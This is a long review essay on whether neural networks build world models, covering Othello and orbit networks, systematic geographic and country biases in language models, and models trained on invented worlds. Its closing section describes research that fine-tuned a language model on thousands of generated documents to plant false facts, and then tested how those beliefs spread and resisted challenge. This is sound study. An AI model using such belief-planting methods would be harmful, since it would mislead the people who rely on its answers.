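Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to five network designs trained on Othello and on the row of positions. One was the transformer, the design behind Othello-GPT and most language models. Others, such as the LSTM and Mamba-2, update an internal state one step at a time. After training, the networks' top prediction was always a legal step on the row, and it was a legal move in Othello more than 99% of the time.

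| Network | Five positions: R-IB | Five positions: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Training on Othello games did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The test was demanding because all the game openings were reorderings of the same ten moves, so a network couldn't recognise identical boards just by checking which moves had occurred.

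The trained networks were worse at distinguishing states that allow the same next moves. On the row, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three steps, so predicting the next step only requires knowing whether the counter is at an end. Similarly, two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for pairs with the same ones. This difference appeared in all five designs and in both worlds.

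They then fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, its board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa says the network reconstructs "enough of" the board to work out the next move. The errors show what training rewarded, since a network can get a disc's colour wrong without making its next prediction worse if the disc doesn't affect any legal move.

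However, two boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs than two random boards, so a network that merely confused similar boards would show the same gap. Similarity may also lower the D-IB scores in general, because the invented labels treat boards that differ by one disc as unrelated. Even someone who knew Othello perfectly might guess that two nearly identical boards have the same label.

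Comparing individual squares avoids much of this problem. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a transformer on random Othello games and used linear probes to decode the board. At every layer, squares that affected the legal moves were easier to decode than squares that didn't, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

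Rofin and colleagues also traced which parts of the training signal led the network to learn about each square. One part comes from predicting the next move, and another from predicting later moves, which draws on activations from earlier in the game. The rest arises because the network applies the same parameters at every move, so it also performs computations learned at one point in a game at other points.

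The immediate prediction helped the network learn the contents of squares that affected the next move. Its contribution for the other squares was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts still helped there. This explains why the network represents discs on those squares, but less reliably. Grouping by legal moves therefore describes where the internal board is weak, but the board contains more information than which moves are legal.

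If the training objective causes the weakness, a different objective should reduce it. Teoh and colleagues prove that a network would not have the weakness if it perfectly predicted both the next token and its own next internal state. The proof works backwards from the end of a sequence. The last internal state before the end must be enough to predict the final token. If one state is enough to predict everything after it, so is the state before it, because the network can use that earlier state to predict both the next token and the next state. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves but different futures would therefore need different internal states.

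### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed to learn Newton's law, starting with its input. The 7,000 bins for each coordinate start training with unrelated random embeddings, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa's group released, a linear probe decoded the coordinates from these embeddings with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), this is a typical error of about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

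Liu and colleagues call this poor map a "deal breaker" because gravitational force depends on distance. But the network predicted positions very precisely, so it must have had better information about them in some other form or in later layers. The poor embeddings may have made forces harder to learn, but they don't show that the network couldn't compute distances.

Using fewer bins improved the map. In small networks trained on waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Vafa's group had found that these worked less well than bins, perhaps partly because small errors accumulate when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions. Liu's group added random noise to the inputs during training to make the networks robust to such errors, and continuous coordinates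 then gave better predictions than bins.

These networks still didn't learn Newton's approach until the researchers shortened their context, the number of earlier positions available for each prediction. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star and $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third adds the star's pull. Two positions are therefore enough if the mass is known. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and follow it.

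| What a linear probe decoded | $R^2$ with 2 positions | $R^2$ with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context, which fits an ellipse to the orbit as Kepler did, made better predictions than the other network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that represented forces less precisely.

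These results change how to interpret the original failure, because Vafa and colleagues tested for one particular world model, as their method requires, and a network can fail that test while having another. An ellipse counts as a world model even though it omits the force, because the size and shape of an orbit are facts about the world and are simply related to the activations. But Liu's group found the ellipses in their own networks, so the original network may not have had them.

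The recovery of Newton's forces also depends on every star in the data having the same mass, which makes the force a function of the planet's position alone. In the original data, stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun. A context of two positions would not be enough there, because the same two positions lead to different orbits around a light star and a heavy one. Liu and colleagues also didn't edit the decoded force to test whether the network uses it to predict the next position.

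Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and repeated the force test with networks of about the original size. They changed the coordinates to the planet's movement relative to its star. They also added a training task in which the network predicts how its own activations change as the planet moves. Together, these changes raised the average agreement between predicted and true force directions from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect.

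The recovery is partial. Gravity always points towards the star, so a network with both positions could get the direction exactly right. The result also comes from a single training run of each network. Again, the better forecasts and the better force directions came from different networks. A design that used the distances and relative motion between bodies predicted orbits with less than half the squared error of the network with the best force directions.

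### Knowledge that fine-tuning doesn't use

A network can also fail to transfer what it has learned even though it still holds the information. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) distinguishes this from the case where a representation has lost a distinction that the new task needs. When the distinction survives, transfer can still fail because it can't be decoded by a single rule. For example, a table of temperatures might use Celsius in some rows and Fahrenheit in others. Someone who knew the unit for each row could recover every temperature, but one formula applied to all the rows would give wrong results. In one experiment, a reversible change of coordinates that varied from sample to sample made reuse fail, and undoing the change made reuse possible again.

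Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without telling the models that these ten numbers were forces. The models' predictions of the force at the remaining moments were mostly poor. But all three had trained on text about physics and could presumably state Newton's law of gravity, so their failure to apply it to unlabelled numbers doesn't mean that they lacked it.

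Edits to Othello-GPT had already shown that a network trained on Othello games can represent the board and use it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues' own results suggest that training on games also helps with new tasks. They fine-tuned networks to predict which colour had more discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black had more discs along the edge. Pre-training on games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96% on the first task, from 86 to 97% on the second, and from 97 to nearly 100% on the third.

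Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe do better on these tasks, but they give the correlations without their signs. Their combined score is R-IB divided by 1 − D-IB. Its correlations with accuracy, recalculated from the published figures, are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse. An untrained network with an extreme score accounts for part of this, but the correlations stay negative without it. The paper's data therefore don't support using the combined score to predict how well a network will transfer.

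The probe can still show what information fine-tuning uses. A network that has read a game has information about both the board and the order of moves, and fine-tuning can use either. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85, but its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. The fine-tuned copies became less likely to give the same label to different move orders that led to the same board. If fine-tuning had relied on the board alone, they would always have given those sequences the same label.

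## What systematic errors say about the training text

Psychologists studied people's mistakes about geography long before anyone tested language models on it. The misjudgement about San Diego, California, and Reno, Nevada, comes from an experiment in which people in San Diego drew a line on a circle to show the direction of Reno. Most drew it towards the northeast, but Reno lies northwest of San Diego because the coast of California slants to the east. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, took such errors as evidence that people remember the direction between two places only if both are in the same state or country. For any other pair, they proposed, people work out the direction from the positions of the larger regions. Most of California is west of Nevada, so people conclude that San Diego is west of Reno.

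Tversky (1981), in *Distortions in memory for maps*, treats such systematic errors as consequences of normal processing. Researchers now reason similarly about language models, and they often also treat a model's errors as evidence about its training text.

The psychological experiments give two reasons for caution about this. *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) reports that Stevens and Coupe found the same distortion in people who had learned invented maps. An invented map can't be wrong about its own towns, so these people had learned from correct material, and the error arose in how they stored or used it. In another experiment it describes, people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, estimated distances between US cities while imagining themselves on either the east or the west coast, and they exaggerated the distances between cities near their imagined position. The researchers assigned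 the coasts at random, so both groups had presumably learned the same geography, and the difference came from the question. Tversky doubts that people have a single coherent map of a place, and adds that it is hard in practice to tell a distorted memory from biased use of an accurate one.

### The Reno question for language models

In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) asked three models 14 questions of this kind, ten times each. The models had to give the direction from one city to another, choosing from northeast, northwest, southeast and southwest. In seven of the questions, the positions of the cities' states, countries or continents suggested the wrong answer.

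| Model | Questions where regions mislead | Other questions | San Diego to Reno |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16% correct | 86% correct | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 33% correct | 86% correct | 2 of 10 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 7% correct | 89% correct | 0 of 10 |

The two sets of questions are not equally hard. If one city lies almost due east of another, it is hard to tell whether the direction is northeast or southeast. In the misleading questions, the true direction was on average 12 degrees from due north, south, east or west, compared with 19 degrees in the others. The angle can't explain everything, because the lines from Rome to Philadelphia, Monaco to Chicago and Lisbon to New York are all about 2 degrees from due west, yet every model was always wrong about the first two and always right about the third. But the usual answer to all three was "northwest", so a model that gave this answer for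 any trip from Europe to the United States would have had the same results on these three.

The answer key is also questionable, because Fulman and colleagues compared latitudes and longitudes, as on a flat map. On a globe, the shortest routes from Rome to Philadelphia and from Monaco to Chicago start towards the northwest, and the shortest route from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto starts slightly north of east. The models' usual answers to these three questions are therefore defensible, although the researchers marked them as wrong. On the other four misleading questions, GPT-3.5 scored 28%, GPT-4 58% and Llama-2 13%. These scores are still well below those on the control questions, but GPT-4's gap is about half as large as it is across all seven misleading questions.

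A follow-up, *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2024), added Google's Gemini and other kinds of distortion. Accuracy was 24% on questions designed to mislead and 87% on the rest. In all ten trials, GPT-4 answered that Pittsburgh was closer to Philadelphia than New Haven was. Pittsburgh is in the same state as Philadelphia but about 450 kilometres away, while New Haven is about 250 kilometres away. When the researchers replaced New Haven with Johnstown, which is also in Pennsylvania, GPT-4 always answered correctly. They used only a few questions of each kind and say the study isn't a statistically valid assessment. In 2026, Truong and colleagues found that newer models still tended to put Toronto north of Portland.

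Fulman and colleagues suggest three possible sources for these errors. People may have written their own mistakes into the training text. The text may contain true but simplified statements, such as that the United States is south of Canada. Or the models may tend to follow associations even when the text is accurate. The researchers say their method may not be able to distinguish these sources. They noticed that GPT-4 could give the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still get the direction between them wrong. It had evidently learned where the cities were, so the error doesn't show that its training text lacked the right information.

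### Which country a model assumes

The answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" depends on the country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) used 44 such questions in 12 languages to test which country a model assumes when the question doesn't name one. Across 32 models, answers to questions in languages other than English included the US answer 50% of the time. Some of these matches are coincidences. A model that answers 21 when asked in Indonesian for the drinking age may be giving the Indonesian age, which is also 21. The researchers calculated that such overlaps would account for 26 of the 50 percentage points, and treat the remaining 24 as bias towards the United States.

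Part of this gap comes from how the measure treats lists. Suppose a question has four possible answers, one of them American. A model that picks one at random will include the US answer 25% of the time, while a model that lists two at random will include it 50% of the time, without any preference for the United States. In the study, 17.5% of responses gave a correct local answer and added the US one. Only 6.5% replaced the local answer with the US one, as when a model answered a French question about the signing of the constitution with the date the US Constitution was signed. The study also didn't check for answers from other foreign countries, so it can't show that models add American information more often than, say, British or Japanese information.

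Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared countries that share a language. They scored each country by dividing its share of the models' answers by the share expected if the models treated all countries alike, so a score of 1 is neutral. Answers to questions in Spanish favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. The logarithm of a country's population predicted these scores with an $R^2$ of 0.41, compared with 0.14 for population itself. Each tenfold increase in speakers was associated with a score 0.19 higher, so a country with 100 million speakers would score only 0.38 more than one with a million.

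The researchers attribute this pattern to training, but they measured each country's population, not the amount of text about it. The logarithmic relationship could arise because the amount of text about a country grows more slowly than its population, or because the models compress differences in the text. It could also come from the scoring, which counts each country at most once per question, so a populous country's score soon approaches a ceiling. More than half of the variation between countries remains unexplained. Wealth, publishing and internet use could affect how much people write about a country.

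### Errors that cluster on the map

Where errors occur can also be informative. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) studied decision models, which are language models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. In one task, the models chose which of 100 labels described an everyday photograph. Four open-weight models were right 63 to 64% of the time, while a network trained on photographs from the same collection was right 50% of the time. But the four models' errors were three to five times as clustered on the map as the network's.

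Wongso and colleagues corrected their measure of clustering for accuracy, because a model that is wrong almost everywhere gets a high raw score no matter where its few correct answers are. They shuffled the "right" and "wrong" marks among the locations, recalculated the score and subtracted this new score from the original. If errors occur at random places, the result averages zero, whatever the accuracy. The open-weight models scored between 19.5 and 28.2, and the comparison network scored 5.9.

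Even the corrected score means little when a model is close to guessing. When given only a photograph's coordinates, the open-weight models chose the right label at most 6.8% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Nearly all of their answers were wrong, so the places where they failed are almost no evidence of what they had learned. Similarly, the smallest Qwen model answered "Land" everywhere on henry's map, so its errors match the oceans exactly, but the match is not evidence that it had learned where the oceans are.

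Wongso and colleagues suggest that the clusters in the photograph task may reflect how unevenly web data cover the world's regions. The clusters could also arise because photographs of the same subject come from the same place. For example, one of the labels is "alcatraz", after the former prison in San Francisco Bay. A model that failed to recognise the prison would produce a cluster of errors there even if its training text covered California thoroughly. The comparison network had trained on examples of every label, so it was less likely to fail to recognise a subject.

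The clustering also varied by dataset. On satellite images, the models' errors were only slightly more clustered than the comparison network's, and in one of two collections of species photographs they were less clustered. For the other collection, the researchers combined each model's answer with a separate estimate of which species live at the photograph's location, which reduced the clustering scores from 34–54 to 6–7. Much of that clustering therefore came from the models not using information about where species live.

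In a second task, the models rated the people of 2,000 places for qualities such as intelligence. All six models gave lower ratings where infant mortality was high. These ratings have no true values, so researchers can't measure their error, but an unbiased model would give ratings unrelated to location. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated nearly every place at about 5.0 for intelligence, which made it seem almost unbiased, but the small differences between its ratings still correlated with infant mortality.

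### Errors that follow the probability of the answer

Some of the best evidence that errors reflect the training text comes from tasks where the probability of the answer should make no difference. Decoding a simple cipher, for example, means moving each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, whatever the message is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would still do better when the correct answer was probable text, because the models had learned by predicting text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

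Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. Shifting letters by 13 places is a well-known way to hide text on the internet, where it occurs more than 100 times as often as shifting them by 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13, but given the same sentence shifted by 12, it produced a fluent, unrelated remark about the apocalypse.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives another example. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The high score for 30 doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 counted those lists well, because a model that answered "30" for every list of about that length would get every 30-letter list right and every 29-letter list wrong.

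A small calculation shows how the text and the model's ability could combine to produce such an error. Suppose that "30" is five times as common as "29" in the text. Suppose also that the network counts imprecisely, so that a list of 29 letters produces evidence of strength 0.4 for 29 and 0.3 for 30. If the network weighs this evidence by how common each number is, the odds of answering 30 rather than 29 are

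$$\frac{P(30)}{P(29)} = 5 \times \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 3.75,$$

and it gives the wrong answer 79% of the time. A network that counts more precisely, with evidence of 0.98 for 29 and 0.01 for 30, makes the same error only 5% of the time. The text hasn't changed, but the error has almost disappeared.

OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason before it answers, fits this account fairly well. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But it did almost equally well on common and rare versions of several tasks. For example, it formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time from the second letters.

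o1 used far more reasoning tokens for the acronyms from second letters. It sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order equally well, but did substantially better on alphabetical order when McCoy and colleagues made the task harder by using only words that began with the letter i. Current models are far more capable than o1, and errors can't reveal this kind of effect on a task that a model always gets right. Researchers would have to use harder tasks or measure how much reasoning each answer takes.

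### Dating a model's knowledge

An outdated answer may show when a model's training text was written. Kazakhstan's capital, Astana, was called Nur-Sultan between March 2019 and September 2022. A model that answers "Nur-Sultan" must have learned from text written after the first change. A model that answers "Astana", which is correct today, may have learned from text written before 2019 or after 2022, so in this case the wrong answer is more useful for dating the text.

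But the answer "Nur-Sultan" doesn't show that the text ended before September 2022. Suppose a country moves its capital, and the training text contains 1,000 pages about the capital from each of the ten years before the move and 1,000 from the year after. Only one page in eleven names the new capital, so a model that followed these frequencies would usually give the old one, even though its text covered a full year after the move. Old pages also stay online, so web pages collected in 2024 may date largely from earlier years.

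Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, such as October 2023 for the version of GPT-4o that Karimi and colleagues tested. If the model has information about a later event, either the date is wrong or the model received newer information in some other way, such as a web search. A lack of information about an earlier event is weaker evidence about the cutoff, because the training text may rarely have mentioned the event. Outdated answers therefore indicate roughly when most of the text on a subject was written, which may differ between subjects.

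### One wrong map from two texts

Even a very regular error can have more than one source. Imagine two countries, Norland in the north and Sudland in the south, with two towns each. A learner reads text that gives the latitude of each town. If the text mentions a town $n$ times, the learner estimates its latitude as

$$\frac{n}{n+1} \times \text{stated latitude} + \frac{1}{n+1} \times \text{average for the country}.$$

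This rule is reasonable because a figure that appears only once may be a mistake, and the country's average is a sensible guess. Suppose the learner reads either text A, which states false latitudes 99 times each, or text B, which states the true ones once each.

| Town | True latitude | Text A (99 mentions) | Map from text A | Text B (1 mention) | Map from text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alby, Norland | 52° | 50° | 49.98° | 52° | 50° |
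| Brin, Norland | 44° | 46° | 46.02° | 44° | 46° |
| Corva, Sudland | 46° | 44° | 43.98° | 46° | 44° |
| Dale, Sudland | 38° | 40° | 40.02° | 38° | 40° |

The two maps are almost identical. Both wrongly put Brin north of Corva, much as people and models put Toronto north of Portland. Nobody could tell from the maps that one text was entirely false and the other true.

Changing the texts would distinguish the two cases. If text B gave its true figures 99 times, the learner would put Brin at 44.04° and Corva at 45.96°, in the right order, but more copies of text A would change almost nothing. Removing every statement about which country a town is in would also correct the map from text B, because the learner would have no country average to use, but the map from text A would stay wrong.

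### Other causes of the same error

The training objective can cause errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a well-trained base model, which has only learned to predict text, should still make certain kinds of errors. A model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know" or by repeating sentences from its training text, but it would then predict new text poorly. To predict well, it has to give some probability to many plausible continuations. If someone asks for the birthday of a person the training text hardly mentions, most of those continuations are wrong.

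The wording of a prompt can also produce a pattern in a model's responses. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave models requests unrelated to place, such as writing a metaphor about time. Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the location under test in 0.04% of its responses. When the prompt included a user profile and an instruction that both named the user's country, the figure rose to 31.7%. When both gave the location as "Unknown", it was still 2.86%, about 72 times the original rate. Some responses treated "Unknown" as the name of a place, such as a kingdom. Someone who saw only these responses might attribute the references to the training text, even though the form of the prompt produced them.

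The list of possible answers can have a similar effect. According to *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), models that process images and text make more errors about where objects are when the list includes an extra spatial word. Adding an irrelevant word increases errors much less.

Karimi and colleagues interpret the differences between models' maps of regions such as Kashmir and California as signs that the training text covers the world unevenly. But their only evidence is the models' answers, and DeepSeek-V3's maps were fragmented or smooth depending only on the form of the question. The mistakes Wolfram and Schein found in GPT-4o persisted through rewording and translation, but a stable mistake could still come from the training text, the training objective or a lack of capacity.

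### Telling the causes apart

Researchers could connect errors with the training text more convincingly by predicting the errors in advance. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, so researchers could count how often that text mentions each town and country, and how often it gives correct and incorrect directions. Before testing the model, they could list the questions they expect it to answer incorrectly. If false statements cause the errors, the model should fail on the pairs of towns for which the text gives the wrong direction. If the model relies on regions, it should also fail on pairs that the text never compares, wherever the positions of the regions suggest the wrong direction.

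Mor-Lan and colleagues included OLMo models in their tests, so someone could repeat their analysis with counts of text in place of population. Even if those counts predicted the errors well, that wouldn't prove the text caused them, because countries with more text also tend to differ in wealth, population and language.

A more direct test would be to train two small networks in the same way, but leave the statements suspected of causing an error out of one network's text. If the error disappears, those statements contributed to it. If it remains, the result is harder to interpret, because other text may carry the same information. The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues erased every direct link between them. Similarly, removing every sentence that compares Toronto with Portland might leave the error intact, because the text would still describe Canada as the country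 north of the United States.

If limited capacity causes a systematic error, a larger model trained on the same text should make fewer errors of that kind. Mor-Lan and colleagues found instead that answers about the United States became more common in larger models. Limited capacity is therefore an unlikely explanation for those answers, provided that the smaller and larger models were trained on the same text.

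Later training had an even clearer effect. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. They gave both the same three example questions so that the base models would answer in the right form. In every family of models, the further training increased the bias towards the United States. It also tended to reduce the differences between countries that share a language. The original training text can't explain these changes, because both versions had learned from it.

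The further training made the models list more answers, and the models whose lists grew most also showed the largest increase in US answers, with a correlation of 0.95. This fits the earlier point about how the measure treats lists. But the base models also had some bias, and the original training text is still a plausible source of that bias.

Wongso and colleagues made a similar comparison. On everyday photographs, the two general models that developers had turned into decision models scored 15.4 and 17.1 for clustering. The comparison network scored 5.9, and the decision models scored 19.5 to 28.2. Most of the additional clustering was therefore present before the models became decision models.

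*SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) traces another bias, the association of particular kinds of place with men or women, through the stages of a model's development. It finds that the association is stronger than real-world distributions would justify. Comparing the model with the world can't show why, because the training text may already exaggerate the difference or training may amplify it. To distinguish these causes, researchers would also have to measure how strong the association is in the text.

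Naming the country in the question removes one more possible cause, because the model no longer has to guess which country the user means. When Mor-Lan and colleagues did this, the more accurate models gave the US answer in a larger share of their remaining errors. That share can rise even when the number of such errors falls. For example, a weak model might give 8 American answers among 40 errors (20%), and a stronger model 4 among 10 (40%). The result suggests that American answers disappear more slowly than other errors as models improve.

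An error may also have more than one cause. In the example of the imprecise counter, the network mistook 29 for 30 in 79% of cases. The rate would fall to 43% if both numbers were equally common in the text, and to 5% if the network counted more precisely. Since either change would reduce the error, a researcher who tested only one might blame the text alone or the network alone.

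## Models taught a false, invented or outdated world

Researchers who trace a model's errors to its training text often have to guess what that text contained. They can avoid this by choosing or writing the text themselves so that it differs from the world in a known way. A model that has read thousands of pages giving the wrong oven temperature for cakes, and repeats that temperature, is inaccurate about cakes but has learned its text correctly. Related questions and probes can then show whether the false temperature is part of a consistent picture or only a phrase the model repeats. This is much harder to test with ordinary text, because correct answers look the same in both cases.

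### A city identified by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but replaced each city's name with a label such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a named city. The researchers used only named cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't identify a labelled city from its neighbours. They also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures the model had memorised.

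If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be Paris, Halifax in Canada, or anywhere else on a circle about 18,800 kilometres around. The distance to a second city usually narrows this to two points, and the distance to a third rules out one of them. To identify Paris, a model therefore has to combine statements from separate training examples with what it has already learned about other cities.

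The researchers fine-tuned ten models, with about 5,000 statements per place. For distant cities left out of training, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named it correctly 56% of the time. They also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The training data contained no questions of either kind. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed.

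The fine-tuned models were worse at distances below 2,000 kilometres, probably because they had never produced such small numbers in training. Someone who tested only those distances might have concluded that the models hadn't located the cities. In another task, the researchers trained models on the results of coin flips and asked how biased the coin was. The models often answered wrongly, but for 22 of 24 models, the researchers could tell whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

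The city experiment shows that the models connected new statements with stored geography, but the stored geography need not be a map. A model that had memorised a list of distances from Paris to many other cities could identify Paris by matching that list with the distances in the new statements. All five places are world-famous, so the training text may well contain such lists. An unremarkable spot in the countryside would be a harder test, because the model would have to work out what lies nearby.

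### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small networks from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of geography. The training data came from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, but the networks received only arbitrary labels and the answers to geometric questions. For example, one line gave the distance between cities c_0865 and c_4879 as 769. The seven tasks included distances, angles, compass directions and the areas of triangles.

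Networks could learn six of the seven tasks individually with high accuracy, but their internal arrangements of the cities differed. The distance task produced threads, the angle task a curved sheet and the compass task separate clusters. Networks trained on two or three tasks had much more similar arrangements, even if they had no task in common. In the network trained on all seven, a plot of the activations along the directions in which they varied most looked like a world map, although nobody had fitted a probe to the coordinates.

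Park then invented 100 cities, called them Atlantis and placed them in the middle of the Atlantic. Marcus had objected that a probe of Llama-2 put North American cities in the sea, but in this experiment the training data put the cities there. Park fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 examples of one task that included Atlantis, along with some of the original data and a few examples of the other tasks. The network could use the new cities in all the tasks to a significant extent when it learned about them from angles, but only for distances when it learned about them from distances.

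Distances to enough known cities fix a position, so the data contained the information. The network stored it in a form that it couldn't use for the other tasks. Adding a second task didn't solve the problem, since pairs of tasks that included distance tended to do worse than the better of the two tasks alone. Park also fitted a linear probe to 4,000 real cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distances. A network that had learned about Atlantis from the start located it as well as any other place, so the unusual position didn't cause the errors.

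A network with a good map can therefore learn correct facts about a new place without adding the place to its map. GPT-3.5 did better with its distances and directions, perhaps because City 50337 was only a new name for a place it already represented, while Atlantis needed new positions. The models also differ greatly in size. Park doesn't explain why the distance task has this effect.

### Thousands of documents about one false fact

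Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, they started from a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The facts differed in how strongly they conflicted with what Llama had already read.

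| Kind of false fact | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Event after Llama's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the text |
| Event shortly before the text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialised knowledge |
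| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers tested how far a false fact spread by setting tasks that depended on it but didn't mention it. One set of documents gave the standard temperature for baking cakes as 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). The tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. For most of the false facts, the answers were usually consistent with the falsehood. A well-written system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) also worked. Direct edits to the network's parameters often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others.

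The spread is weaker evidence of inference than GPT-3.5's success with the unnamed cities, because the documents described some of each fact's implications. A model might answer a question about bakery safety from a document on that subject. Fine-tuning can also make a model bring up the planted fact in answer to unrelated questions, and the researchers took steps to reduce this. In one comparison, they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description. The model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Testing recall alone would have missed this difference, though varied documents are also more likely to cover the topics of the indirect questions.

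The planted facts also mostly survived challenges. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against it for four turns. Models that had only been told the false fact in a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents usually kept it and often argued back. Letting a Qwen model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. As a control, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend a fact was true. It gave the false answer to simple questions but did poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning, so training on documents does more than make a model pretend.

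The least plausible facts were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that a model gave to the false answer before training predicted how well the fact would take hold, with an $r^2$ of nearly 0.6 on most measures. Changing the people and institutions in the documents to more or less credible ones had no clear effect. Whether a fact takes hold seems to depend more on how well it fits the model's earlier training text than on who vouches for it in the documents.

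Later work found more limits. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept whatever facts appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenges the model abandoned those facts more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* repeated some earlier experiments with planted facts and concluded that language models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs. The model that both used and rejected the false law of gravity fits this description.

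### Probes for truth

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes on the model's activations to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the planted facts. Except for the most egregious falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the planted statement as true and the original fact as false. Because the probes were reliable on ordinary facts, these errors suggest that the model represents the planted falsehoods in much the same way as facts it has learned correctly.

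However, models given the false fact only in a prompt produced the same result, even though they often abandoned it when challenged. The probes may detect what is true according to the prompt, so this result can't show that a model has lastingly learned a falsehood.

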